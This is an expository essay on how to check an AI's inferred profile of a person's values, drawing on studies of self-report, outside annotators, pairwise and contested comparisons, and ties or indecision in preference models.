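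In other cases, the participants knew something that the AI could not learn from the chats. A business analyst had joked that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the AI gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting nobody to shame her. She had given herself a 3, and explained that being shy was not the same as caring what other people think. A doctoral student had rated being wealthy at 5, but the AI gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab for lunch. He reasonably found the connection forced.

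The AI also treated silence about a topic as indifference to it. One participant, a doctoral student in educational technology, had rated his country's security at 5. The AI gave it a 2 and explained, writing as him, that it was not really something he thought about. He had never discussed it with Day, but people rarely mention wanting a stable country when they text a friend. Yet he agreed with the explanation when he read it, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

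Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and the details support them. In the blind comparison, this student chose his own survey chart. He began to doubt his choice only after the AI gave its explanation. He had sent just 70 messages, the fewest of the 20 participants, so the explanation that persuaded him was based on very little evidence.

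The explanation may have helped him see himself more clearly. He thought that people can answer surveys in ways that make them feel better, and that the AI had sometimes caught what he really believed rather than what he wanted to believe. Perhaps he had given national security a 5 because it seemed the responsible answer. We can't tell from the interview, because nobody asked him again after the explanation's influence had faded.

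Research on a task with checkable answers gives some reason to side with Yun and colleagues. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. The student's screen showed him the AI's score and explanation. If people defer too readily to such displays about facts they could look up, they may well do the same about their own values, which they can't look up.

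### What outside readers can see

An outside evaluator has no self-image to protect and can judge everyone's evidence by the same standard. But the evaluator sees only what the person happened to write or do, and evaluators often disagree about how to interpret it.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar reports that researchers on a project based at the University of Helsinki found little agreement between annotators when they tried to create a standard for testing automatic value labelling. They took 140 parliamentary speeches, 20 from each of seven collections in different languages or countries, and extracted the sentences that mentioned AI. Colleagues labelled each speech with up to three values from a list of 67. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one annotator, so agreement could be measured for only 40 speeches. It was poor on every measure except one, a kappa above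 0.2 for the Finnish speeches, which counts as fair.

Some of the reasons are specific to the exercise. With 67 values and up to three labels, an annotator could choose from more than 50,000 possible answers, and the list included near-synonyms such as compassion and empathy. Annotators also differed in caution. One declined to name a value for seven of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven.

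It was also unclear whose values they should label. In one British speech, Olukemi Badenoch acknowledged that many fellow MPs enjoy driving and see driverless cars as a threat, then asked them to consider people who hate driving. Pretnar Žagar points out that both groups could be defending independence, since the first wants to stay independent of the machine and the second could become more independent by using it.

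A pairwise comparison about a named person avoids much of this, since the evaluator considers only two values and knows whose they are. But judging still isn't easy. The two evaluators in the Dutch study compared only two values at a time and disagreed more often than not.

Researchers often settle such disagreement by majority vote. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Will Annotators Disagree?* that this can hide useful information, especially when the task is subjective. They explore ways to predict which arguments will divide readers over the values behind them. In a values check, arguments like these would be good ones to take to the person concerned, because more outside opinions would add little.

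Outsiders could agree perfectly and still be wrong about the person. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could identify people's emotions. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the strangers shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

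Kappa between the outsiders' majority labels and the authors' own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Strangers from a similar background did slightly better than the others (average F1 of 0.32, against 0.28), and the language models did best, at 0.40. The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked (50 percent, against 29 percent for the similar strangers). When they named an emotion, both the models and these strangers were right 38 percent of the time.

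Values may be easier to read than emotions in one respect, since they should show up repeatedly across a month of messages, while a feeling may affect only one post. Authors can also mislabel their own feelings, so not every mismatch was the stranger's error. Still, the study used the authors' own labels to measure what strangers miss, which a values check that uses only outside evaluators can't do. The models in Li and colleagues' study are now old, but even they beat the human readers, which makes it doubtful that human outsiders should be the standard for a current AI.

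### Predicting what someone else would say

In vicarious annotation, raters predict what another person would answer instead of judging what that person values. Researchers have mostly used it for groups. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) studied ratings of 2,338 YouTube comments on American cable news videos. Raters said whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people with different political leanings. Researchers can recruit fewer people from a group if another group can predict its reactions well; otherwise, they have to ask that group directly.

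Independents predicted Republicans' reported reactions more accurately than Democrats did, and predicted Democrats' reactions more accurately than Republicans did. But Pandita and colleagues found an agreement of only 0.354 between the Independents' majority predictions and the Republicans' own majority answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Republicans also agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when reporting their own. They may have shared a stereotype of the other side, so agreement among predictors is not a good reason to trust them.

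Predicting one individual is a different task, and the AI in Yun and colleagues' study was already doing it. It was told to answer each item as if it were the user, so a perfect performance would have reproduced the user's misreadings and habits along with their values. The AI failed to predict the Korean marketing consultant's cautious, middling answers, which lowered its accuracy score, but she then chose its chart over her own.

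A close friend or partner would be a natural choice for predicting an individual, since they have seen the person in many settings and know things the person wouldn't think to mention. These studies instead used strangers, colleagues of the researchers or members of a rival political group, so their results probably understate how well a human judge other than the person concerned could do.

### Does human judgement define human values?

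Another argument is that people must have the last word on values, however fallible they are. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind made it in a post about how humans and AI could share the work of evaluating AI systems. They wrote that AI may become better than people at rating many kinds of output, but that human values are an area where humans are "definitionally more accurate".

A commenter called Charlie objected that people's answers do not give direct access to an underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes they reject their own answers on reflection, as the food pantry director did when he disowned his pairwise choices. This would be a paradox if people were always accurate about their values.

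Bridgers and colleagues replied that a human value has to be one that humans actually hold. If no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, then the action doesn't accord with human values. They acknowledged that people can report their values wrongly because of time pressure, poor incentives or a badly designed task. They also accepted that "accuracy" was a misleading word and proposed calling humans the source of information about human values. Charlie agreed with this but thought that AI should learn a notion of values that is robust to human inconsistency, and argued that an AI able to predict a human committee's verdict would no longer need the committee to meet.

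The revised claim is right, but it is about humanity, whereas a values check is about one person. An AI could attribute to someone a set of priorities that millions of people would endorse and still be wrong about that person. Adapted to one person, the argument is that a value is mine only if I hold it, so facts about me determine whether an estimate of my values is right. A consensus of outside readers therefore can't be the final standard. It also follows that predicted verdicts can replace real ones only after somebody has compared the two, which is what a values check does.

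My answers about my own values can still be wrong. When the trade marketer reread the leadership questions, she changed her answers, though her values presumably stayed the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and there is no reason to think people avoid this problem when they judge themselves.

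The student who came to doubt his concern for national security is a harder case, because he had not misread anything. Appealing to what he would say under the best conditions doesn't help until someone specifies those conditions. The AI's explanation gave him more to think about, but it also influenced him with a fluent argument for one side. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that AI assistance could help people overcome their biases, but in his case it may have introduced one.

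The person concerned is still the best judge of what they value, provided that the researcher protects their judgement from the AI's influence. They should answer the comparisons before they see the AI's estimate. The researcher can then show them the relevant messages, without the AI's score or explanation, and let them revise their answers. Finally, the researcher can show them the AI's reasoning. Recording their answers at each stage would show whether they change their minds because of the messages or because of the AI's reasoning.

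Outside evaluators can then help find out why an estimate failed. Given what the business analyst wrote, many readers would probably have agreed with the AI that she feared being shamed. Her disagreement suggests that the chats were misleading, and a better model might have made the same mistake. But when the AI inferred a person's attitude to wealth from a kebab, its reasoning was at fault, because no sensible reader would have made that inference. More conversation would not necessarily have fixed that error.

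## Which pairs should be compared, and what should the judge be asked?

A researcher has to decide whether to show the judge two values, two concrete cases or two profiles of the whole person. An AI that does well on one kind of pair can do badly on another.

The shortest question is about two values, such as whether privacy or safety matters more to this person. The answer tests the AI's estimate of the person's priorities, since any ranking the AI has inferred directly predicts which value the judge will choose. But the judge has to imagine situations in which the values would matter, and these may differ from the ones the AI learned from. Comparing two cases, such as two train routes, gives the judge something definite to choose between. If the AI's prediction matches the judge's choice, that shows the AI can predict choices of that sort, although it may be right for the wrong reason.

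Comparing two profiles tests whether the estimate fits the person as a whole, but each answer carries little information. Yun and colleagues' participants each gave a single answer about all 19 values when they chose between two charts, so a chart with one bad mistake could easily have won.

### Ranking privacy first and choosing safety

Suppose someone says that privacy matters twice as much to them as safety. They are about to hike alone in winter, and an app offers to share their location with mountain rescue until the evening. The table shows each option's score from 0 to 10 for how well it serves each value, with privacy then counted double.

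| Option | Privacy | Safety | 2 × privacy + safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the location private | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| Share it for the day | 8 | 9 | **25** |

This person shares their location without contradicting themselves, because a day of tracking reduces their privacy only a little and makes them much safer. If the app also sold the data, the privacy score for sharing might fall to 1 and the total to 11, and they would refuse.

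In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give a similar example, in which a driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability but takes the slower of two routes because it saves so much fuel. They warn that such weights depend on the units of measurement. Scoring the hiker's safety out of 100 instead of 10 would cut its weight to 0.1. Privacy would then seem to matter twenty times as much as safety, though the hiker would make the same choices.

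A researcher who saw only the hike might conclude that this person puts safety first. An AI with the correct ranking could also mispredict the person's choice about the hike if it assumed that the higher-ranked value always wins. Some people may decide that way and refuse any loss of privacy, whatever they would gain. They would give the same answer as the hiker when comparing the words "privacy" and "safety", so only a concrete case would tell them apart.

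### Which option serves the value, and which do you prefer?

A judge can answer two kinds of question about a pair of cases. A value-specific question, such as "Which of these routes is more comfortable?", tests whether the AI understands what comfort means to the person. An overall question, such as "Which route would you take?", also tests the AI's estimate of their priorities. If the AI gets the overall answer wrong, the value-specific answers help show why. For example, the AI might predict that someone who values nature will support a solar park, when they actually oppose it for the sake of the landscape. They would say that the park is bad for nature, and the researcher would know that the AI had misunderstood the value rather than its importance.

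Recent work on learning value systems uses both the overall question and the value-specific one, but real people have answered only the overall one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues studied train routes using nine real choices from each of 388 Swiss travellers. A single set of weights for the whole group matched 80.7 percent of a traveller's choices on average. The researchers computed the value-specific answers from their own definitions of the values. The AI reproduced those answers perfectly, which shows that it learned the definitions, but we don't know whether the travellers would accept them.

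In the 2026 article, all the people are simulated. Firefighters balance professionalism, meaning good practice, against proximity, meaning saving lives above all else. Drivers on a map based on Shanghai's roads weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the AI on 1,000 random pairs of action sequences or routes. On value-specific questions, it was right 98.7 percent of the time about proximity, 99.5 percent about professionalism and always about the drivers' values. On overall questions, it scored above 99 percent for every type of firefighter and between 95 and 99.8 percent for the drivers. But the researchers had given it exact figures for how often each simulated agent would take each action, which nobody has for a real person.

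Even with that help, the AI got some of the drivers' priorities wrong. One type of driver gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two thirds to efficiency. The AI estimated 15, 41 and 45 percent, yet it still predicted 95 percent of that driver's preferences. Faster roads on this map also tend to use less fuel, so routes that are good for efficiency are usually good for sustainability too, and choosing between them barely distinguishes the two values. The AI would pass a check built from such routes despite its mistake. The researcher needs pairs in which the values conflict, such as a fast route that burns a lot of fuel and a slow one that doesn't.

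*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for asking both overall and value-specific questions. The researchers simulated 28 agents, each driving a car through a grid of streets. Every agent answered both kinds of question about pairs of trips, and could call two trips equal. The researchers kept half of the answers for testing and compared their new method with an existing one, PbMORL.

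| Question about two trips | PbMORL | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer overall? | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Which does more to reach the destination? | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Which is safer for pedestrians? | 75.0% | 88.3% |
| Which is more comfortable? | 64.9% | 74.8% |

The two methods perform almost equally well on overall preferences, but the existing method is much worse at recognising safe trips, and neither is good at recognising comfortable ones. The difference on safety could matter a great deal on a new map, where safety might conflict with speed more often.

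Simulated agents can't show how well either method would work with people. They choose by adding up weighted scores, as the method assumes, and "comfortable" has the same definition for all of them. With real people, the value-specific question should go to the person concerned, because an outside evaluator would answer it using their own idea of comfort.

### "More important to you" and "wiser"

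Some studies ask people to compare values by something other than how strongly they hold them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked which value is wiser. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4 interviewed each of them about what a chatbot should consider when answering a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then summarised each person's answer as a value, described by what someone who holds it pays attention to when choosing.

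Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser (yes, no or not sure). Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser than an old one in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the start. Participants also saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, and 89 percent of them said its position was fair.

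These answers are about what people should value, so they can't test an AI's estimate of what someone actually values. A father may agree that listening to his son is wiser than insisting on obedience, and still insist on obedience every evening. An AI that inferred from his messages that he puts obedience first would be right about him, but would fail a check that asked which value was wiser.

The agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Eighty-five values make 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows can connect only a small share of them, so there is limited room for cycles. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. If it consistently ranked the same values as wiser, and participants tended to go along with a good story, the graph would have few cycles whatever the participants thought beforehand. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing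 story might sway people and say more work is needed to find out how much. One test would be to give half of the participants an equally persuasive story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If a majority of each half said yes, the arrow would reflect the story more than the values.

### All pairs, random pairs or contested pairs

Having the judge compare every pair is the most complete check, but 19 values make 171 pairs. If that is too many, a researcher can draw pairs at random or choose pairs on which two methods disagree, as Liscio and colleagues did in the Dutch energy study.

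Suppose methods A and B each rank five values, which makes ten pairs, and they agree on eight. Let s be the number of those eight that both get right, and let a and b be the numbers that A and B get right among the other two. Then

accuracy of A = (s + a)/10 and accuracy of B = (s + b)/10,

so the difference between them is (a − b)/10, and s drops out. Two questions are therefore enough to compare the methods exactly. If the judge sides with A both times, A is 20 percentage points more accurate than B.

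But we learn nothing about s from the two answers. It could be anything from 0 to 8, so A's accuracy could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent, and B's from 0 to 80 percent. On the two contested pairs alone, A would score 100 percent and B zero, but neither score measures how good the method is.

Two randomly drawn pairs would give a rough but unbiased estimate of each method's overall accuracy. However, they would often fail to distinguish A from B, because 28 of the 45 possible draws (62 percent) contain neither contested pair.

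The two approaches work well together. The judge could compare both contested pairs and four of the eight agreed pairs, chosen at random. If the methods were right on three of those four, the researcher would estimate that they were right on six of the eight, giving an estimated overall accuracy of 80 percent for A and 60 percent for B. This saves only four questions here, but the saving grows with the number of values. With 19 values and the same rate of agreement, there would be about 34 contested pairs, and adding 30 randomly chosen agreed pairs would bring the total to 64 questions instead of 171.

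### The same idea in perception research

Vision scientists face a similar problem, since they can't show people every possible image. In 2008, Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed maximum differentiation competition. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* explains that this method takes two models of perception and creates a pair of images for which one model's response differs as much as possible while the other's stays the same. If people see an obvious difference, that is evidence against the model that predicted none. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* contrasts this single visual test with the conventional approach of fitting models to thousands of measurements.

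*Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* used the same reasoning to study how confident people feel about what they have seen. The study first simulated four models, then tested people only under the conditions where the models' predictions diverged most. This revealed differences between two models that had previously seemed to explain the data equally well. A researcher checking inferred values can write cases in the same way. The winter hike, for instance, separates an AI that always follows the higher value from one that weighs the stakes.

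Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, applied the idea to eleven image classifiers. They collected 168,000 photographs and, for each pair of classifiers, chose the 30 on which the two labels differed most in meaning. Five graduate students then had to judge only 1,650 images. In 53.5 percent of these, one classifier was right and the other wrong. Both were right in 32.9 percent, often because a photograph showed two objects, and both were wrong in the rest. Wang and colleagues state that the method "cannot give an absolute performance measure" and should complement ordinary accuracy tests.

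Reward models score an AI's responses as a stand-in for human preferences. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them on 450 contested pairs of responses, instead of the 10,000 comparisons needed to judge every pair. The rankings stayed stable over five runs, more so than rankings from 450 randomly chosen pairs. The judge was another AI, Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5 percent of a 200-pair sample.

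The best reward model matched the judge on 91.6 percent of its contested pairs and the worst on 24.9 percent. A score below 50 percent doesn't mean a model is useless, because the scores depend on which models are compared. Whenever two models choose different responses and the judge must pick one, one model matches the judge and the other doesn't. The ten scores therefore average about 50 percent (49.9 here) however good or bad the models are as a group.

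Choosing contested items can also exaggerate the gaps between methods. *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models* (2021) gives an example of three models that get four, three and two of six test items right. Two well-chosen items are enough to rank the models correctly, but the models score 100, 50 and 0 percent on those two items, compared with 67, 50 and 33 percent on all six.

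A values check should use only pairs that the methods put in opposite orders. Luo and colleagues measure disagreement by putting all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and comparing how far apart each model scores two responses. Applied to values, this measure would find a large disagreement if one AI put nature 0.9 above thrift and another put it only 0.1 above. But both AIs rank nature first, so a judge's choice between the two values could not show which AI was more accurate.

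The most serious drawback is that contested pairs never expose a mistake that both methods make. Two AIs reading the same chats might both treat silence about a topic as indifference, as Yun and colleagues' AI did, and the researcher would never ask about it. This is another reason to include some randomly chosen pairs on which the methods agree.

### Order, labels and controls

A researcher can easily favour the AI by accident, for example by always printing its preferred value first. Suppose a judge picks the first item without thinking in one comparison out of ten, and the AI matches 60 percent of the judge's considered answers. The AI would score 64 percent if its choice always came first and 54 percent if it always came second. Randomising the position gives 59 percent on average, close to the true 60 percent. The careless answers remain, but they no longer systematically help or hurt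 the AI. Researchers can estimate how much position affects the judge's answers by showing some pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time.

The order of the questions may matter too. Someone who has just said which of two routes is greener has sustainability on their mind, and may lean towards the greener route when asked which they prefer. Half of the judges could answer the overall questions first, so the researcher can compare the two groups.

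The wording shouldn't reveal the AI's answer. In the Dutch researchers' diagram, an AI asks a user to confirm that privacy matters more than social recognition. This would be a poor model for a check, since people can agree out of politeness. Asking "Which matters more to you?" avoids this problem. When judges compare whole profiles, the researcher can hide which one came from the AI, as Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues did, so that judges don't defer to it. Both profiles should also have the same format and length, or the style may give the source away.

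Attention checks help identify judges who click at random. In a forced choice, such a judge agrees with any AI about half the time. If one judge in five does this, an AI that matches 90 percent of careful answers will score only 82 percent. The check should test whether people read the instructions, for example by telling them to choose the item on the left. A comparison with a supposedly obvious answer, such as family against power, would be a poor check because it could exclude people whose values are unusual. A judge who passes an attention check can still misread a question.

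Control profiles show how much of a good rating any plausible description would have received. Yun and colleagues' random persona, which participants rated near the middle of the scale, is the best evidence that these controls are needed. An opposite profile is much easier to beat, and beating it shows only that the AI got the general direction right. Even a random profile may be too easy to beat if most people in the group share some priorities, because it will often contradict those priorities. A profile of the group's average values would be harder to beat. If judges prefer the AI's profile to that one, the AI must have picked up something that distinguishes this person from everyone else in the study.

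## What should a tie or a "don't know" count as?

Suppose a researcher asks someone whether honesty or kindness matters more to them, and they won't pick either. They may think the two matter equally. They may feel torn, with strong reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. They may need more information, such as whether "kindness" means tact or generosity. They may object to ranking such things at all, as a parent might refuse to say which child they love more. Or they may be tired, if they are on question 130 of 171.

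People may answer "tie" or "don't know" for reasons that look the same in the data but have different implications for the AI's estimate. If honesty and kindness matter equally to the person, an AI that put honesty far above kindness was wrong. If the person is torn, an AI that reported a tie was only partly right, because a tie suggests that they won't mind which value they sacrifice, when they will mind either way. If they were tired, the answer reveals nothing about their values.

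How to count these answers also depends on who gives them. An outside evaluator who says "I do not know" is describing the evidence, and the person concerned may have a clear ranking that never came up in their messages. A person's own indecision, however, can be part of their values, so an AI that predicts it has inferred something correctly. Liscio and colleagues separated the two in the Dutch energy study by letting evaluators answer either that two values were equal or that they didn't know. With a single "neither" button, an evaluator who thought a resident cared equally about cost and landscape would have given the same answer as one who thought the resident had written too little to judge.

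A follow-up question can help show whether someone finds two options equally good or is torn between them. If they find two flats equally good, taking £10 off the rent of one should make them prefer it. If they are torn between a flat near their parents and one near their job, £10 will make no difference. This only works with concrete cases, because there is no equivalent small improvement to an abstract value such as honesty.

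### Would you flip a coin for a kidney?

Researchers who learn preferences from choices often assume that people decline to choose only when two options are about equally good. If so, a refusal should count as half a vote for each option, and people forced to choose would split evenly. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption by asking American online workers to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and how much they had drunk before diagnosis. They also read that the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

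One group of 60 had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs. Another group of 62 saw the same pairs but could also answer "flip a coin". In every pair, the same patient was more popular in both groups, and the table adds up the votes for those patients.

| Group | More popular patient | Other patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

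Splitting the coin flips evenly would give the more popular patients 77.3 percent of the second group's votes, and ignoring the flips would give them 88.7 percent. The first group gave them 83.4 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under forced choice, so many of the people who wanted a coin flip must have been leaning one way.

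McElfresh and colleagues found that both differences were statistically significant. Their test treats every vote as independent, although each person cast 15, so it overstates the certainty. Some individual results are still striking. For one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, so the choice would have looked easy from their answers alone, but 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin wanted to do so.

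The researchers report the same pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. An AI that learned only from the forced answers might conclude that these people think one drink a week should decide who lives.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision is not random choice. That fairly describes how people behave when they can't decline to choose, but some may still have wanted a real coin flip. Someone may lean slightly towards the patient who drinks less and still think it wrong to let a difference of one drink decide, which would make a lottery the fair solution. The researchers mention this interpretation themselves. Such a person has both a preference between the patients and a value against acting on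 it.

### Five explanations for indecision

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues offered the coin option to 132 people and withheld it from another 132. Each person judged 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependants. The researchers then compared five rules for when a person flips a coin. Under each rule, every patient has a utility, a weighted sum of the three features, and every participant has a personal threshold. The table covers the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once.

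| Rule | The person flips a coin when | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | the patients' utilities are closer than the threshold | 29 |
| Large difference | the utilities are further apart than the threshold | 11 |
| Both poor | both utilities are below the threshold | 8 |
| Both good | both utilities are above the threshold | 22 |
| No clear winner | neither patient is better on every feature by at least the threshold | 0 |

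A small neural network fitted another 30 people best, a standard choice model five, and random answering one.

The rules allow for inconsistency by giving each possible answer a score S and making its probability proportional to e^S. Under the small-difference rule, the score for choosing patient A is A's utility minus B's, the score for choosing B is B's utility minus A's, and the score for the coin is the threshold. With a threshold of 1 and two equally good patients, the person chooses the coin with probability e/(e + 1 + 1), or 58 percent. If A's utility is 2 higher than B's, the person chooses the coin 27 percent of the time and A 72 percent of the time.

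Closeness was the most common of the five explanations, but the 22 people in the "both good" row seem to have chosen the coin flip because both patients had a strong claim, which sounds more like being torn than being indifferent.

The table can't reliably show why any particular person hesitated. McElfresh and colleagues fitted each rule to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20, and the margins were small. For the median participant, the small-difference rule gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 43 percent, compared with 41 percent for the standard choice model and 33 percent for guessing. The table also implies that 11 people flipped a coin because one patient was clearly better, which is hard to believe. The "both good" rule fitted only one of the 132 people who had no coin option. The researchers suggest that people may use this rule only when they are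 free to decline, or that the study's assumptions about forced answers may be wrong.

### Should people be allowed to decline?

Adding a third option can overturn a study's main finding. The Moral Machine experiment asked people online whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Its results suggested that people want cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the format, which made everyone choose a side. When they let people choose equal treatment, most did.

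Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), the team behind the Moral Machine, argued in reply that Bigman and Gray had described equal treatment in flattering terms. Bigman and Gray's own second study used a less positive description, and the share of people choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Paulo and Bigman later acknowledged that people can also understand "equal" treatment in different ways. A car that must hit either a man or a woman could select one at random, or it could never swerve. Both policies ignore sex, but only the first gives the two people the same chance of being spared.

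In a values check, some people may choose "Both values are equally important to me" because it sounds balanced and mature. "Neither matters more to me than the other" is plainer, but it still doesn't distinguish someone who is torn from someone who doesn't care.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues concluded from nine experiments that offering a "no opinion" option may not improve survey data and may hide opinions that people really hold (*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, 2002). People with the least education and those who put little effort into the survey were the most likely to choose the option, and respondents chose it more often later in the questionnaire. The option is usually meant to stop people from inventing opinions, but leaving it out did not make the remaining answers less consistent over time.

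This is a serious worry with 171 pairs, because a bored judge who answers "equal" forty times in a row will look like a person with hardly any priorities. But the kidney results show that forced choice can also mislead, by making a reluctant choice look like a firm conviction.

The best compromise is probably to let people decline to choose, then ask which item they would pick if they had to. This shows the researcher both that they were reluctant and which way they lean, and declining no longer saves effort because it leads to another question. People who object to ranking the items should be able to skip the follow-up, perhaps after briefly giving a reason.

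### Torn or indifferent?

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a precise way to distinguish conflict from indifference. They assume that a person has several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting family. For each pair of options, they add up how strongly the priorities favour A and, separately, how strongly they favour B, counting more important priorities more heavily. If a and b are the two sums, then

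total evidence = a + b and difference = a − b.

The person is indifferent if the total falls below a threshold. They are in conflict if the total reaches the threshold but the size of the difference is less than a set fraction of the total. Otherwise they choose the option with more support. The table uses 0.25 for both the threshold and the fraction.

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference | State |
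|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifferent |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | In conflict |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Chooses A |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it can't distinguish the first two rows. This misses a large distinction in Flanigan and Si's examples, where someone might be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but in conflict about whether it hits their mother or a thousand strangers.

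To see whether real people show signs of indecision, Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which each participant talked through three kidney decisions. They coded the transcripts by hand, and also with an AI model, for explicit statements of difficulty, self-correction, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort at having to choose. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so in at least two decisions. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a patient with a dependant who would gain ten years of life and a patient without dependants who would gain twenty.

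The figure of 18 is generous because it includes hedges such as "probably" and "I guess", which people say when they think aloud about almost anything. Going back and forth before reaching a firm decision isn't indecision either. Still, the person who expected to lose sleep was clearly not indifferent.

### What forced answers do to an estimate

Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when indecisive people have to choose. Each simulated person had five priorities with random weights and compared candidates for a scarce resource. An AI chose the questions and estimated the weights, assuming the person followed the Bradley-Terry model. When a simulated person was indifferent or conflicted, they chose using one of three habits.

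| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the AI's choices were than the best available ones, according to the person's own weights. The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap.

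On average, the AI chose almost as well as it would have with the correct weights, but its weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, the AI overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs, by an average of 0.13 where all the weights add up to 1. In a values check, an AI trained on forced answers could therefore predict a person's choices well while telling them that their top value matters more to them than it does.

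In a second set of simulations, people could report their indecision. Flanigan and Si measured the AI's error by adding up the differences between the estimated and true weights, so the error could range from 0 to 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 when the AI used reports of indecision and 0.34 when it ignored them. The error was 0.16 for simulated people who always gave a definite answer in the way the AI expected. The AI that used the reports needed about 25 questions to bring its error below 0.05.

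A tie can show roughly how much someone values something. If a driver takes the greener of two routes although it is five minutes slower, we learn that the lower emissions are worth at least five minutes to them. If they can't decide when the greener route is twelve minutes slower, we learn that the lower emissions are worth about twelve minutes.

The AI learned almost as much from a general "I can't decide" as from separate reports of conflict and indifference. The distinction is still useful when an AI acts on someone's behalf, because it can safely make a choice for them if they are indifferent but should probably consult them if they are torn.

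The simulated people were ideal respondents, however. They reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise, and the AI knew the general form of the rule that produced their answers. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid effort, which is Krosnick's point, and that the gains may be smaller when the AI doesn't choose the questions. When the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most things, reports of indecision no longer beat definite answers. (Flanigan and Si also prove that some priorities leave no trace in pairwise answers, which is a separate problem.)

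### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

Statisticians worked out how to include ties in the Bradley-Terry model more than fifty years ago. In Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, two items with strengths a and b tie with a probability that depends on the square root of their product and on a tie parameter t:

P(A chosen) = a / (a + b + t√(ab))

P(tie) = t√(ab) / (a + b + t√(ab))

Suppose nature has a strength of 4 for someone, thrift has a strength of 1, and t is 1. The square root of 4 × 1 is 2, so the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. This person picks nature with probability 4/7, calls it a tie with probability 2/7 and picks thrift with probability 1/7. If both strengths were 1, the chance of a tie would rise to 1/3. A larger t makes ties more likely for every pair.

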